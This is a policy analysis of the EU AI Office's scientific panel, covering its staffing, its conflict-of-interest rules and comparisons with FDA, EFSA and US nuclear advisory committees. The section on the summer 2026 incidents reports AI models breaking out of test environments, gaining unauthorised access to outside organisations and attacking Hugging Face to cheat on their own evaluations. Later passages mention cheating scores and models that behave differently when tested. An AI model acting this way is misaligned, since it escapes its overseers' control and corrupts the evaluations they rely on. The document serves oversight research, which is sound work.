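The AI Office unit that deals with frontier models is small, but it has far more working time than the panel. Published figures for its size differ slightly. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that, before the office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people. The latest figure is about 40, from a New York Times article of 27 September summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

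None of the three sources explains who is included. A few vacancies could explain the difference, as could staff on loan from national governments, if one count includes them and another doesn't. Whichever figure is right, the unit has well under the 100 people the chairs of the code's safety chapter wanted.

Forty full-time staff work a total of about 8,800 days a year, roughly 7 to 15 times as many as the panel. Independent testing in four areas would need 25 people. The staff could in principle cover this, but only 15 would be left to read developers' safety reports, prepare requests for information, investigate incidents and handle alerts. The AI Office has hired contractors to help with the testing, and it can call on the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. Staff with cybersecurity backgrounds are well placed to judge a hacking test but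 less likely to know whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, so the panel's biologists could be especially useful to them.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The panel was still new when OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Two of OpenAI's models had taken part, including its flagship, Sol. Stan describes how they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic reported that Claude had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

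Both cases show how badly a dangerous-capability test can go wrong when the model is good at hacking. In the press release for its brief on the OpenAI incident, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI identified three conditions that had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Better isolation would address the environment but not the goal, so governments have a reason to ask how companies train their models as well as how they contain them.

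It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from a test environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents. But people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

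A scientific panel can't settle that legal question, but it could help determine whether the released version of a model has the same tendency to break out. If it does, the public faces a risk whether or not the law covers the original test. Finding out would take new tests on the released version, and probably some on the version that escaped.

### The record so far

The Commission opened applications for the panel in June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and closed them on 14 September. It appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after the deadline (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The delay did less harm than it might have, since the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. In future the Commission can replace members faster from a reserve list of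 suitable applicants.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative with them until then. He interprets the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

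Virkkunen told the panel about the requests at a special meeting on 9 October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests had gone to the developers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Members also discussed the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

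OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies to disclose every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The press reported the requests on 14 October, so panel members may have had less than a week to suggest questions, unless the AI Office sent more requests later.

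This is the best evidence so far that the panel can be useful at short notice. Unlike the UN panel, which had to rely on what others had disclosed about the OpenAI incident, the EU panel could help decide what the companies were asked next. It is hard to tell how much difference the panel made, because the Commission has not said which questions came from the panel and which from the AI Office. Any investigator would think to ask about every breach. The experts' contribution would be more impressive if they had suggested, for example, which logs would show whether a model had tried to hide its actions.

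On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting in Brussels and online, the first at which members met in person. In the morning the AI Office described its enforcement work and the subjects it wanted scientific advice on, and invited members to propose others. In the afternoon the members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and sociotechnical risks, CBRN, and loss of control. Almost a quarter of their two-year term had passed by then. That is a slow start for a field where a model can be out of date in a few months, though part-time members probably couldn't have done much over the summer.

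In early December the AI Office was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Critics find this too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like, and that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-changing field. His criticism applies more to the Commission than to the panel, which can't open an investigation or impose a fine.

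There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert. The European Commission mentioned none when it updated its page on the panel on 5 November or when it reported on the November meeting. An unpublished alert is possible, because the regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for secrets, but doesn't expressly require it for alerts. If there has been no alert, that is weak evidence that the panel is failing, because the AI Office already knew about the summer's incidents and was acting on them, so an alert would have added little. A fairer test will come when members see a danger that the AI Office has missed or is ignoring.

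### What the panel adds, and what it can't do

The best argument for the panel is its range of expertise. The call for experts listed eight areas, from measuring the computing power used in training to CBRN risks and the theft of models. It also asked for people who could assess effects on fundamental rights. An office with 40 safety staff could hardly employ a specialist in each, and it wouldn't have enough work for some of them. Appointing members from outside Europe widens the choice. Eleven of the 60 members, one fewer than the rules allow, are nationals of countries outside the group that fills the reserved seats, including two each from the United States, Britain and Canada.

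The panel also has a formal standing that individual critics lack. The AI Office can ignore a worrying result on a professor's website, but if 31 panel members turn that result into an alert, the office has to evaluate it and make a decision. Members don't need the office's permission to start work on an alert. An academic with a permanent post also has less to lose from an unwelcome warning than a contractor who hopes for more work or an official whose superiors want to avoid a dispute with Washington.

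These advantages depend on someone else producing good evidence. The regulation gives the panel no computers, test environments or engineers, so it can't test a model itself. Members could still recommend useful tests, but the AI Office or its contractors would need the time and access to run them.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises an argument by an analyst named Farrell that the EU should combine British testing skills with its own legal powers. Farrell notes that the UK's AISI published thorough tests of a model's hacking ability within six days, but that this approach relies on developers' goodwill. The AI Act gives the EU a firmer legal basis for oversight, so Farrell recommends strengthening the panel along with outside evaluations. The combination makes sense, but the panel's legal powers are already reasonable for an advisory body, and stronger ones wouldn't make up for a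 lack of testers. More paid time and faster access to evidence would probably help the panel more.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts, including individual panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. Before appointing a panel member, it must consider whether the appointment would compromise any task the member is already doing for the panel, and if so, it gives that task to someone else. The member then works for the Commission, using whatever access to the model the Commission has obtained, and doesn't need a vote of the panel. The Commission has mentioned no such appointment in its public accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November.

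This route could bring in rare skills for a few weeks. A specialist in deceptive behaviour might design a test, watch the first runs and work on the results with AI Office staff. The route would be a poor way to staff every evaluation, since each appointment takes someone away from another job and possibly from a panel task. If the AI Office wants members to help in the four weeks before a release, it will need to agree their dates, pay and security arrangements beforehand, and have a test system ready when they arrive.

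## Choosing experts who are both qualified and independent

People learn to test frontier models by working with them. The few places that offer this work are developers, some government institutes, and a handful of specialist evaluators that depend on developers for access. A government can find many virologists with no connection to the AI industry, but very few virologists have spent the past year trying to get dangerous advice out of unreleased models. Many of those who have will have worked for a developer or for an evaluator that depends on one, so stricter independence rules reduce the number of them a government can appoint.

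### What the EU rules allow

Under the European Commission's regulation, members of the EU's scientific panel may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models during their two-year term, or have a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. Without that last condition, the rule could disqualify a professor who pays for a chatbot subscription, which is a contract with a developer, or one whose university builds its own AI system for marking exams, since the university may itself count as a provider. But the condition also leaves officials to decide case by case whether, for example, a paid talk at Google matters.

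An earlier draft also banned "financial or other interests" in a provider, as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) noted in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*. ICCL wanted the panel to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. When the Commission adopted the final text, *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported significant changes to the rules on conflicts. The ban on financial interests was gone, and members now declare them instead.

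The declaration form in the European Commission's call for experts is fairly thorough. Applicants list relevant jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, advisory boards and research support from the past five years. They also list patents, shareholdings above €10,000 in any one relevant company, and relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. Research support includes money that went to the applicant's organisation, so a professor whose institute took a grant from a developer has to report it even if she received none of it. Members must update the form when their circumstances change. The form also covers upcoming activities, so someone who has agreed to join a developer should say so before starting.

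Declaring an interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the applicant, keep a member out of particular meetings or drafting work, or require the member to abstain from a discussion or vote. The Commission publishes members' declarations, although it asks search engines not to list them.

The regulation does not require a cooling-off period, a fixed wait between leaving a company and joining the panel. A researcher could leave OpenAI one week and apply the next, provided she declared the job. She could also return to OpenAI the day after her term ended. Returning may be more worrying, because a member who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it but nothing yet to declare.

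### Who is on the panel

Most members work in academia, according to the European Commission, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. It is hard to tell from these affiliations how many members have tested a model.

At least 14 of the 60 members are named as authors on published studies that ran original tests on language models, or on agents built from them: Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Fritz, Gleave, Hernández-Orallo, Hilton, Hobbhahn, Jin, Lukošiūtė, Mazeika, Pacchiardi, Paleka, Smart and Wijk. Andriushchenko, for example, was a lead author of AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. Wijk was lead author of RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on AI research problems.

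The count of 14 is almost certainly too low, since people who test models for companies or governments often can't publish the results. But an author may not have run the tests personally, and some of the studies are several years old. Studying a public model also gives less relevant experience than spending four weeks with an unreleased one. At least three of the 14 have worked at specialist evaluators: Gleave at FAR.AI, Hobbhahn at Apollo Research and Wijk at METR. They are probably among the members best prepared to judge a developer's tests, and a rule against ties to evaluators would have excluded them.

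Universities supply much of the remaining experience. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, lists ten panel members who belong to it, all at universities or research institutes, and five of them are among the 14. Mazeika works at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, which announced his appointment in *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

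The Commission also had to appoint between one and three people from each EU country, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, as long as suitable people applied and the panel still covered the necessary subjects. Every EU country now has at least one member and seven have three, but Liechtenstein has none. The Commission had to prefer the underrepresented gender when candidates were equally qualified.

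In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) blamed national governments for the quotas. Zenner, who works for the MEP Axel Voss, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready for this work, and wanted the Commission to use the exception for missing expertise. He also wanted the panel to include people in their 20s and 30s who work on frontier AI, especially independent evaluators.

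The quotas may well have reduced the panel's testing experience. Of the 11 members from outside the countries with reserved seats, 5 (45%) have published tests, compared with 9 of the other 49 (18%). The numbers are small and the count is incomplete, so this is only a hint. But the Commission filled all but one of the seats open to outsiders, which suggests that it might have appointed more of them if the quotas had allowed it.

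Nationality is also a poor guide to where people work or what they have in common. Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi both work in Tübingen, Germany, but hold outsiders' seats because they are Ukrainian and Egyptian. Three members belong to the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and two more used to, but the five count as Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish. It is fine to appoint several people from a strong centre, but a government that wants a range of views should consider employers and funders as well as nationality.

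### When a member's organisation works for the AI Office

Panel member Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which leads the AI Office's CBRN contractors and is a subcontractor on harmful manipulation. FAR.AI announced the CBRN contract in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* in February 2026, four months before the Commission appointed the panel, so his membership can't have helped FAR.AI win it. Nothing suggests that he or FAR.AI has broken a rule.

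The ban on jobs and contracts covers AI providers and doesn't mention evaluators, so a panel member can have ties to FAR.AI. The member has to declare them, and the Commission has to weigh them when assigning panel work. If the Commission wanted an opinion on whether the CBRN tests FAR.AI is developing are good enough, someone from FAR.AI would be an obvious expert to consult but an unsuitable rapporteur, because they would be assessing their own organisation's work. The same person could reasonably join a general discussion of loss of control, where FAR.AI's contracts would matter much less.

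The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan for the AI Office to score developers' outside evaluators on their skills and their freedom from the developer's financial, managerial or operational influence. If the panel advised on the scoring, members who work for evaluators would be helping to set standards for their own employers. The scores could also help the panel, since they might show how far a member's employer depends on a developer, a dependence that the ban on personal contracts doesn't cover.

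According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Act requires the AI Office to set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest. The Office also helps run the secretariat that applies them. This is awkward when a conflict involves one of the Office's own contractors, because the Office then judges a conflict involving someone it hired. The Joint Research Centre, which also helps run the secretariat, could decide those cases instead.

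A qualified alert needs 31 votes regardless of turnout, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If ten members had to abstain, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. The Commission could avoid this by counting the majority only among members free to vote, though it would probably have to amend the regulation.

### Waivers, recusal and cooling-off periods

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the members of its advisory committees for conflicts of interest before each meeting. US law bars members from taking part in a matter that would directly affect their financial interests, or those of their spouse, minor children or employer, unless the FDA grants a waiver. The FDA can grant one if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict, and it publishes the interest and its reasons before the meeting. If the EU panel had the same rule,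 an employee of FAR.AI would need a waiver to advise on anything that directly affected FAR.AI's contract.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) relies more on excluding experts with conflicts of interest. Its 2017 independence policy introduced a two-year cooling-off period for experts who had worked for, consulted for or advised companies with an interest in their panel's subject. It also limited private money to 25% of an expert's research budget in the relevant field. EFSA can still invite people with conflicts as "hearing experts", who answer questions but don't help to write or adopt the opinion. The EU's AI panel could treat conflicted experts the same way at its public hearings.

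Two years is a long wait in AI. Someone who left a developer, waited two years and then served a full term on the panel would finish four years after leaving. She would still understand how a developer makes decisions, but her knowledge of its models would be badly out of date unless she had spent those years at an evaluator or a government institute.

### Whether financial ties predict votes

The best evidence comes from the FDA, whose committees vote in public. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) studied 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of them, but only 1% of members recused themselves. It found a weak link between some kinds of conflict and votes. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the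 result less favourable to the drug at most of the meetings that could be analysed, but it wouldn't have changed the majority at any of them.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, used a larger sample of 1,379 members who voted on drug questions between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, and those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were not significantly more likely to vote in favour than those with none.

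Neither study proves that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may choose advisers who already like their products. The cause matters less to a government choosing a panel, since the member leans towards the company either way. The results may not fully apply to AI, where the industry has fewer large companies and panels have cast few public votes. Still, they suggest that someone who advises one developer deserves more scrutiny than someone who has done small jobs for several.

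### Excluding conflicts or managing them

ICCL's position has the practical advantage that nobody has to guess whether a tie affected a judgement. If the panel sent an alert about one company's model, the company couldn't dismiss it by pointing out that a rival had paid some of the members. Disclosure alone is a weaker protection than it seems. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when their incentive was disclosed, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

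The main argument for managing conflicts of interest is that experts are scarce. Zenner argues that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry, through grants, testing contracts or policy work. He thinks this is acceptable if the panel has enough members without such ties and is impartial as a group. That works well when all 60 members vote, but a rapporteur and two contributors do the detailed work on a task. If two of the three have ties to the same developer, the other 57 members may not know enough about the evidence to notice a bias. The Commission should therefore look for balance within each team of three as well as across the panel.

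Ties to evaluators differ from ties to developers because they could bias a panel member in either direction. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its models may hesitate to criticise that company, but any organisation that sells tests also benefits when governments think more testing is necessary. These opposing incentives make the member's bias harder to predict, though perhaps also less likely to favour one company consistently.

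On balance, the EU is right to admit people from organizations that evaluate models, because excluding them would deprive the panel of some of its most relevant experience and make it more dependent on what developers report. But its rules on ties to developers are too loose. A ban on owning shares in developers would exclude almost no experts, since members can sell their shares. A one-year wait before working on a former employer's models would also exclude little expertise, because members could still work on other developers' models. For the few tasks that only an expert with a conflict of interest can do, the Commission could follow the FDA and publish the conflict, and its reasons for accepting it, before the work begins.

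## How expert panels work in medicines, food and nuclear safety

In medicines, food and nuclear safety, part-time experts mostly judge evidence that a company has produced and permanent staff have already checked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has about 150 staff for every seat on its advisory committee. In the EU's system for AI, the expert panel has more members than the AI Office has safety staff.

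### From a company's data to a committee's vote

A company needs FDA approval before it can sell a new drug in the United States. Its application includes the records of individual trial patients as well as the company's summary. FDA doctors, statisticians, toxicologists and other specialists reanalyse the data, and inspectors can visit the hospitals that ran the trials. The statisticians repeat the company's calculations and try other reasonable ones, for example by changing how they account for patients who dropped out. The FDA's drug centre had more than 5,000 staff for this and its other work before the job cuts of 2025. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the centre aims to decide within ten months of formally accepting the application, or six months if the drug could be a major improvement.

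FDA staff who want outside advice can call a meeting of an advisory committee, which usually has about a dozen voting members. The meeting normally lasts a day. The company presents its case, the FDA's reviewers present theirs, and members of the public speak. The committee then discusses and votes on questions the staff have written. Rand and colleagues analyzed 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023 at which committees voted on new drugs or new uses, according to HealthDay. Members of the public spoke at 155 of them. Most of these speakers supported approval, and about half were patients or their relatives.

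Committee members don't analyse the patient records themselves. They have a day to question people who have spent months doing so.

### A committee overruled

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, went through all these steps. Its maker, Biogen, tested it in two trials with the same design and more than 3,200 patients in total. Biogen stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. With later data included, one trial showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other showed no benefit. Biogen applied for approval in 2020.

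The FDA's own reviewers disagreed about the drug. The clinical reviewers found the positive trial persuasive and thought they could explain why the other had failed, but the statistician who reanalysed the data was not convinced. The committee met on 6 November 2020. Unusually, the FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing document for it, which must have made it harder for members to tell the agency's views from the company's, though they also had the statistician's objections. On the main question, whether the positive trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, ten of the 11 members voted no and one was uncertain.

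The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021. It used accelerated approval, a procedure for drugs whose effect on a biological marker is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. FDA staff had never asked the committee to vote on whether removing it was enough. Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, said this might be "the worst approval decision" by the FDA that he could remember, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. Biogen announced in 2024 that it was giving up the drug.

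The FDA's reasoning later gained some support when two similar drugs that remove amyloid modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. Its procedure is harder to defend, because an agency that writes the panel's questions can avoid an unwelcome answer by basing its decision on a question it didn't ask the panel. The EU's AI panel has some protection against this because its members can choose the subject of a qualified alert, though they would need someone to do a reanalysis like the FDA statistician's.

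### How often the FDA follows its committees

The aducanumab decision was unusual because the FDA usually acts in line with its committees' votes. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. Wonder (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee votes with US FDA*, reports that they found 88% of the FDA's actions agreed with the committee's vote. An earlier study of 376 votes between 2008 and 2015 found 78% agreement. Audrey Zhang, who co-wrote the earlier study, told BioWorld that people often quoted a figure above 90%.

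The FDA follows negative votes less often than the overall figure suggests. After a committee voted against a drug, the agency declined to approve it in 67% of cases and approved it in about a third, Daval said in a talk reported by AJMC, a US healthcare journal. Such approvals are few in number. The consultancy 3D Communications counted six from 2017 to 2022, or one a year, across all committee votes on drugs, biological products and medical devices, according to the Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

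The evidence is mixed on whether the FDA is generally stricter or more lenient than its advisers. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a study that found the agency more conservative than its committees overall. Daval and colleagues found that it followed favourable votes more reliably than unfavourable ones, which suggests the opposite. The findings may differ because the researchers studied different years or counted disagreements differently.

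High agreement also doesn't prove that committees change decisions. The agency and the committee look at the same data and may both reach the conclusion it supports, and the staff's briefing probably influences the members. The FDA also chooses most of the cases. For drugs and biological products, it has complete discretion over whether to call a committee and whether to follow its advice, according to a RAPS article on reforming the system. The division reviewing the drug usually makes the first decision about calling a committee, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*, so a division that expects a hostile vote could avoid one by not holding a meeting.

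### Fewer meetings, then an uncertain revival

The FDA used its committees much less over the same period, consulting one on 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 and 6% in 2021. Daval said the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that he and his colleagues were concerned about how the agency was choosing when to seek independent advice. Some of the decline may be reasonable, since a committee adds little when a drug clearly works and the staff have seen many like it. The FDA could hold so few meetings only because its staff could review a drug without a committee.

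In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. That year the FDA also held discussions with hand-picked expert panels outside the advisory committee system, on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy. It has since shown renewed interest in the committees, and on 30 September 2026 it began a nationwide search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill current and expected vacancies (FDA, 2026).

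Who sits on a panel will matter as much as how often it meets. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, although there was little evidence that they were safe or beneficial. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called the vote a victory for the agenda of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. The committee that reviewed aducanumab was more cautious than the FDA, but other committees may not be. A committee's caution depends on who appoints its members, and a minister can use a panel's approval to deflect criticism of a decision based on thin evidence.

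The permanent staff are under strain too. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 after a mass departure the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). As of 1 December, it again had a temporary head (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Committees can't compensate for missing reviewers, because they depend on the reviewers' work.

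### Food safety panels that share the drafting

EFSA gives its outside experts more of the work. It has about ten scientific panels, on subjects such as food additives, contaminants and animal health. Each has up to about 20 members, who serve five-year terms and typically meet every month or two. More than 500 permanent staff, mostly in Parma, Italy, support the panels and do other work.

Suppose a company wants to sell food made from an insect that Europeans haven't traditionally eaten. It sends the European Commission a file with the insect's composition, the production process, toxicity data and expected consumption. EFSA staff check that the file is complete and may search the literature or estimate how much of the food people would eat. A working group of panel members and other outside experts studies the file with the staff, sends the company questions and prepares a draft opinion.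 The full panel then discusses, changes and adopts it. Members who disagree can record a minority opinion.

EFSA has nine months to give an opinion on a novel food, not counting time spent waiting for answers from the company. These waits can be long. In February 2018, a company applied for approval of the yellow mealworm, the first insect EFSA assessed, and the panel adopted its opinion in November 2020.

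Drafting opinions takes experts a lot of time, and the EU has tried to move more of it to permanent staff. A 2019 reform of EU food law said that EFSA should ask its own staff or national scientific organisations to draft opinions, which the panels would then review and adopt. Pesticide assessments already relied less on the panel. A national authority makes the first assessment of an active substance, EFSA staff organise a review by experts from other countries, and EFSA publishes the conclusion without a vote by its pesticides panel, which concentrates on general scientific questions and methods.

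Of the three systems, EFSA's is probably the most useful for the EU's AI panel. The panel's rapporteur and two contributors resemble a small EFSA working group, but they don't have hundreds of staff to prepare the material. If someone at the AI Office drafted each opinion first, including the test results and main uncertainties, the three part-time experts could spend their 10 or 20 days on the judgements that need their expertise. A staff draft could steer the experts, so the panel would need access to the underlying results and enough time to reject the draft.

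### One reactor and two reviews

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has been a statutory committee since 1957. It has up to 15 members, who serve four-year terms. It held its 730th meeting in November 2025, an average of ten or eleven a year, and meetings usually last two or three days. Its small permanent staff includes a technical support branch that prepares members for discussions, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*.

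The NRC expected to use about 2,282 full-time equivalents in the 2026 financial year, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). That total includes inspectors, managers and administrators as well as the staff who review reactor designs.

A recent reactor application shows how the work divides. In March 2024 TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates, applied to build a new type of reactor, cooled by liquid sodium instead of water, in Kemmerer, Wyoming. TerraPower had spent five years on engineering and a million staff hours on preparation, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026). At eight hours a day, that is about 570 person-years of work, although much of it must have gone into designing the reactor and would have been necessary even without a regulator.

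The NRC's engineers reviewed the application for 18 months and finished nine months early. They audited TerraPower's work, examined unusual features of the design and did their own preliminary analysis of how its systems would perform. They also reviewed 13 technical reports from the company in parallel, according to the *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (NRC, 2025).

The advisory committee took less than six weeks. A subcommittee met for five days in October 2025, the full committee discussed the reactor at its two-day November meeting, and the committee sent its letter on 16 November. If all 15 possible members had attended all seven days, they would have spent 105 person-days in meetings, or about half of one full-time equivalent, not counting preparation. The committee wrote in its letter, ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*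 (2025), that it had reviewed "selected portions" of the staff's safety evaluation. Sutton (2025), an NRC contact for the review, sent the committee one set of draft chapters late, on the evening of 3 November, for a meeting that began on 5 November.

The committee agreed with the staff that construction could go ahead. It focused on how the reactor controls heat generation, removes heat and retains radioactive material, and on whether the overall safety case was adequate. It also listed issues for the NRC to examine before the reactor can operate, such as sodium fires and whether tests confirm that the passive cooling works. The NRC issued the construction permit in March 2026.

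An earlier case suggests that the second review was worthwhile even though the committee agreed with the staff. In March 2020 the committee pointed out a possible flaw in a small reactor designed by NuScale. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which helps control the chain reaction. In some accidents the water would boil and the steam would leave the boron behind, so water with too little boron could flow back into the core and restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design. The committee had found the problem by reasoning about the design, without building or testing anything.

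### A narrower job for the reactor committee

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reduce the functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum required by law and to focus the committee's reviews on "unique, novel, and noteworthy" issues (Executive Order 14300). The committee began working this way before the NRC changed its rules. For example, it reviewed only the novel parts of five topics in a proposed overhaul of reactor licensing.

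On 17 November 2026, the NRC published a rule to make the change permanent. The public can comment until 17 December, and the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections lead the agency to withdraw it. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the rule ends the committee's compulsory review of applications to extend existing reactor licences, and that 85 such applications are still to come. The committee will also need the Commission's approval to start general safety reviews of its own. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule and told the NRC that it reflects the committee's mission, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

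Gayed, who writes for investors, argues that the committee had become a second regulator, rechecking work the NRC's full-time staff had finished. His argument is reasonable for licence extensions, because the staff have handled many and the reactors are familiar. But the saving there is small. The NRC estimates it at 87.5 review hours per application, or about 7,400 hours for all 85, which is roughly four full-time equivalents and about 0.2% of the agency's staff time in a single year. Ending the committee's three-yearly reviews of safety research saves far more, an estimated 73,100 hours.

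Losing the power to choose its own subjects seems more serious for a panel than losing routine reviews. Outside experts are most useful when they notice something the regulator has overlooked, and they can't do that reliably if the regulator has to approve the subject first. The EU should therefore let its AI panel keep the right to issue alerts on its own initiative, even if it gives the panel less routine work.

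The NRC's staff also fell by about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In the first half of the 2026 financial year, the NRC hired 17 people and lost 289. Fewer engineers will therefore do the first review, and the committee has less freedom to do a second one. Reactors already in operation may be safe for years even if reviews get worse, so the decline could go unnoticed for a long time.

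### What AI evaluation lacks

The table compares the EU's AI panel with the three older systems. The staff figures cover the FDA's drug centre, all of EFSA, all of the NRC and the AI Office's safety unit.

| | FDA drug committees | EFSA panels | US reactor committee | EU AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 12 voting | Up to about 20 each | Up to 15 | 60 |
| Meetings | When the FDA calls them | Every month or two | Ten or eleven a year | Three in the first six months |
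| Permanent staff | Over 5,000 before 2025 | Over 500 | About 2,280 | About 40 |
| Time for a review | 6 to 10 months | 9 months plus pauses, for novel foods | 18 months for Kemmerer | About 4 weeks before a release |
| Approval needed first | Yes | Yes, for novel foods | Yes | No |

Access to data is the smallest difference, at least in Europe, where the AI Office can demand documents and access to a model. The bigger problem is that AI developers don't need approval to put a model on the market. A drug company that sends poor data can't sell its drug, so it has a strong reason to send better data quickly, whereas an AI developer that answers the AI Office slowly can usually keep its model on the market in the meantime.

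AI evaluation also lacks agreed test methods. In the aducanumab trials, Biogen chose the main measure of decline before it saw the results, and everyone agreed on what each trial had found but argued about what the two results meant together. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol's results depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. A panel that received only one of METR's three estimates could reason sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

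The speed of AI development is probably the hardest difference to overcome. An approved drug keeps the same active ingredient, so a trial from 2019 is still evidence about it today, and TerraPower expects to apply for a 40-year operating licence. An 18-month review would be far too slow for an AI model, because at 12 major releases a year, developers would release 18 more models before it ended. A committee that meets ten times a year would also miss many decisions unless it could meet at short notice.

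A further problem with copying the reactor committee is that an AI panel depends more on testers than that committee does on engineers. The NuScale experts could find a flaw on paper because physicists understand how boron, steam and neutrons behave. Nobody can work out what a frontier model will do from a description of how its developer built it, so experts will rarely be able to predict an undiscovered ability that way. Unlike a patient or a reactor, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

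### The reply that good methods take decades

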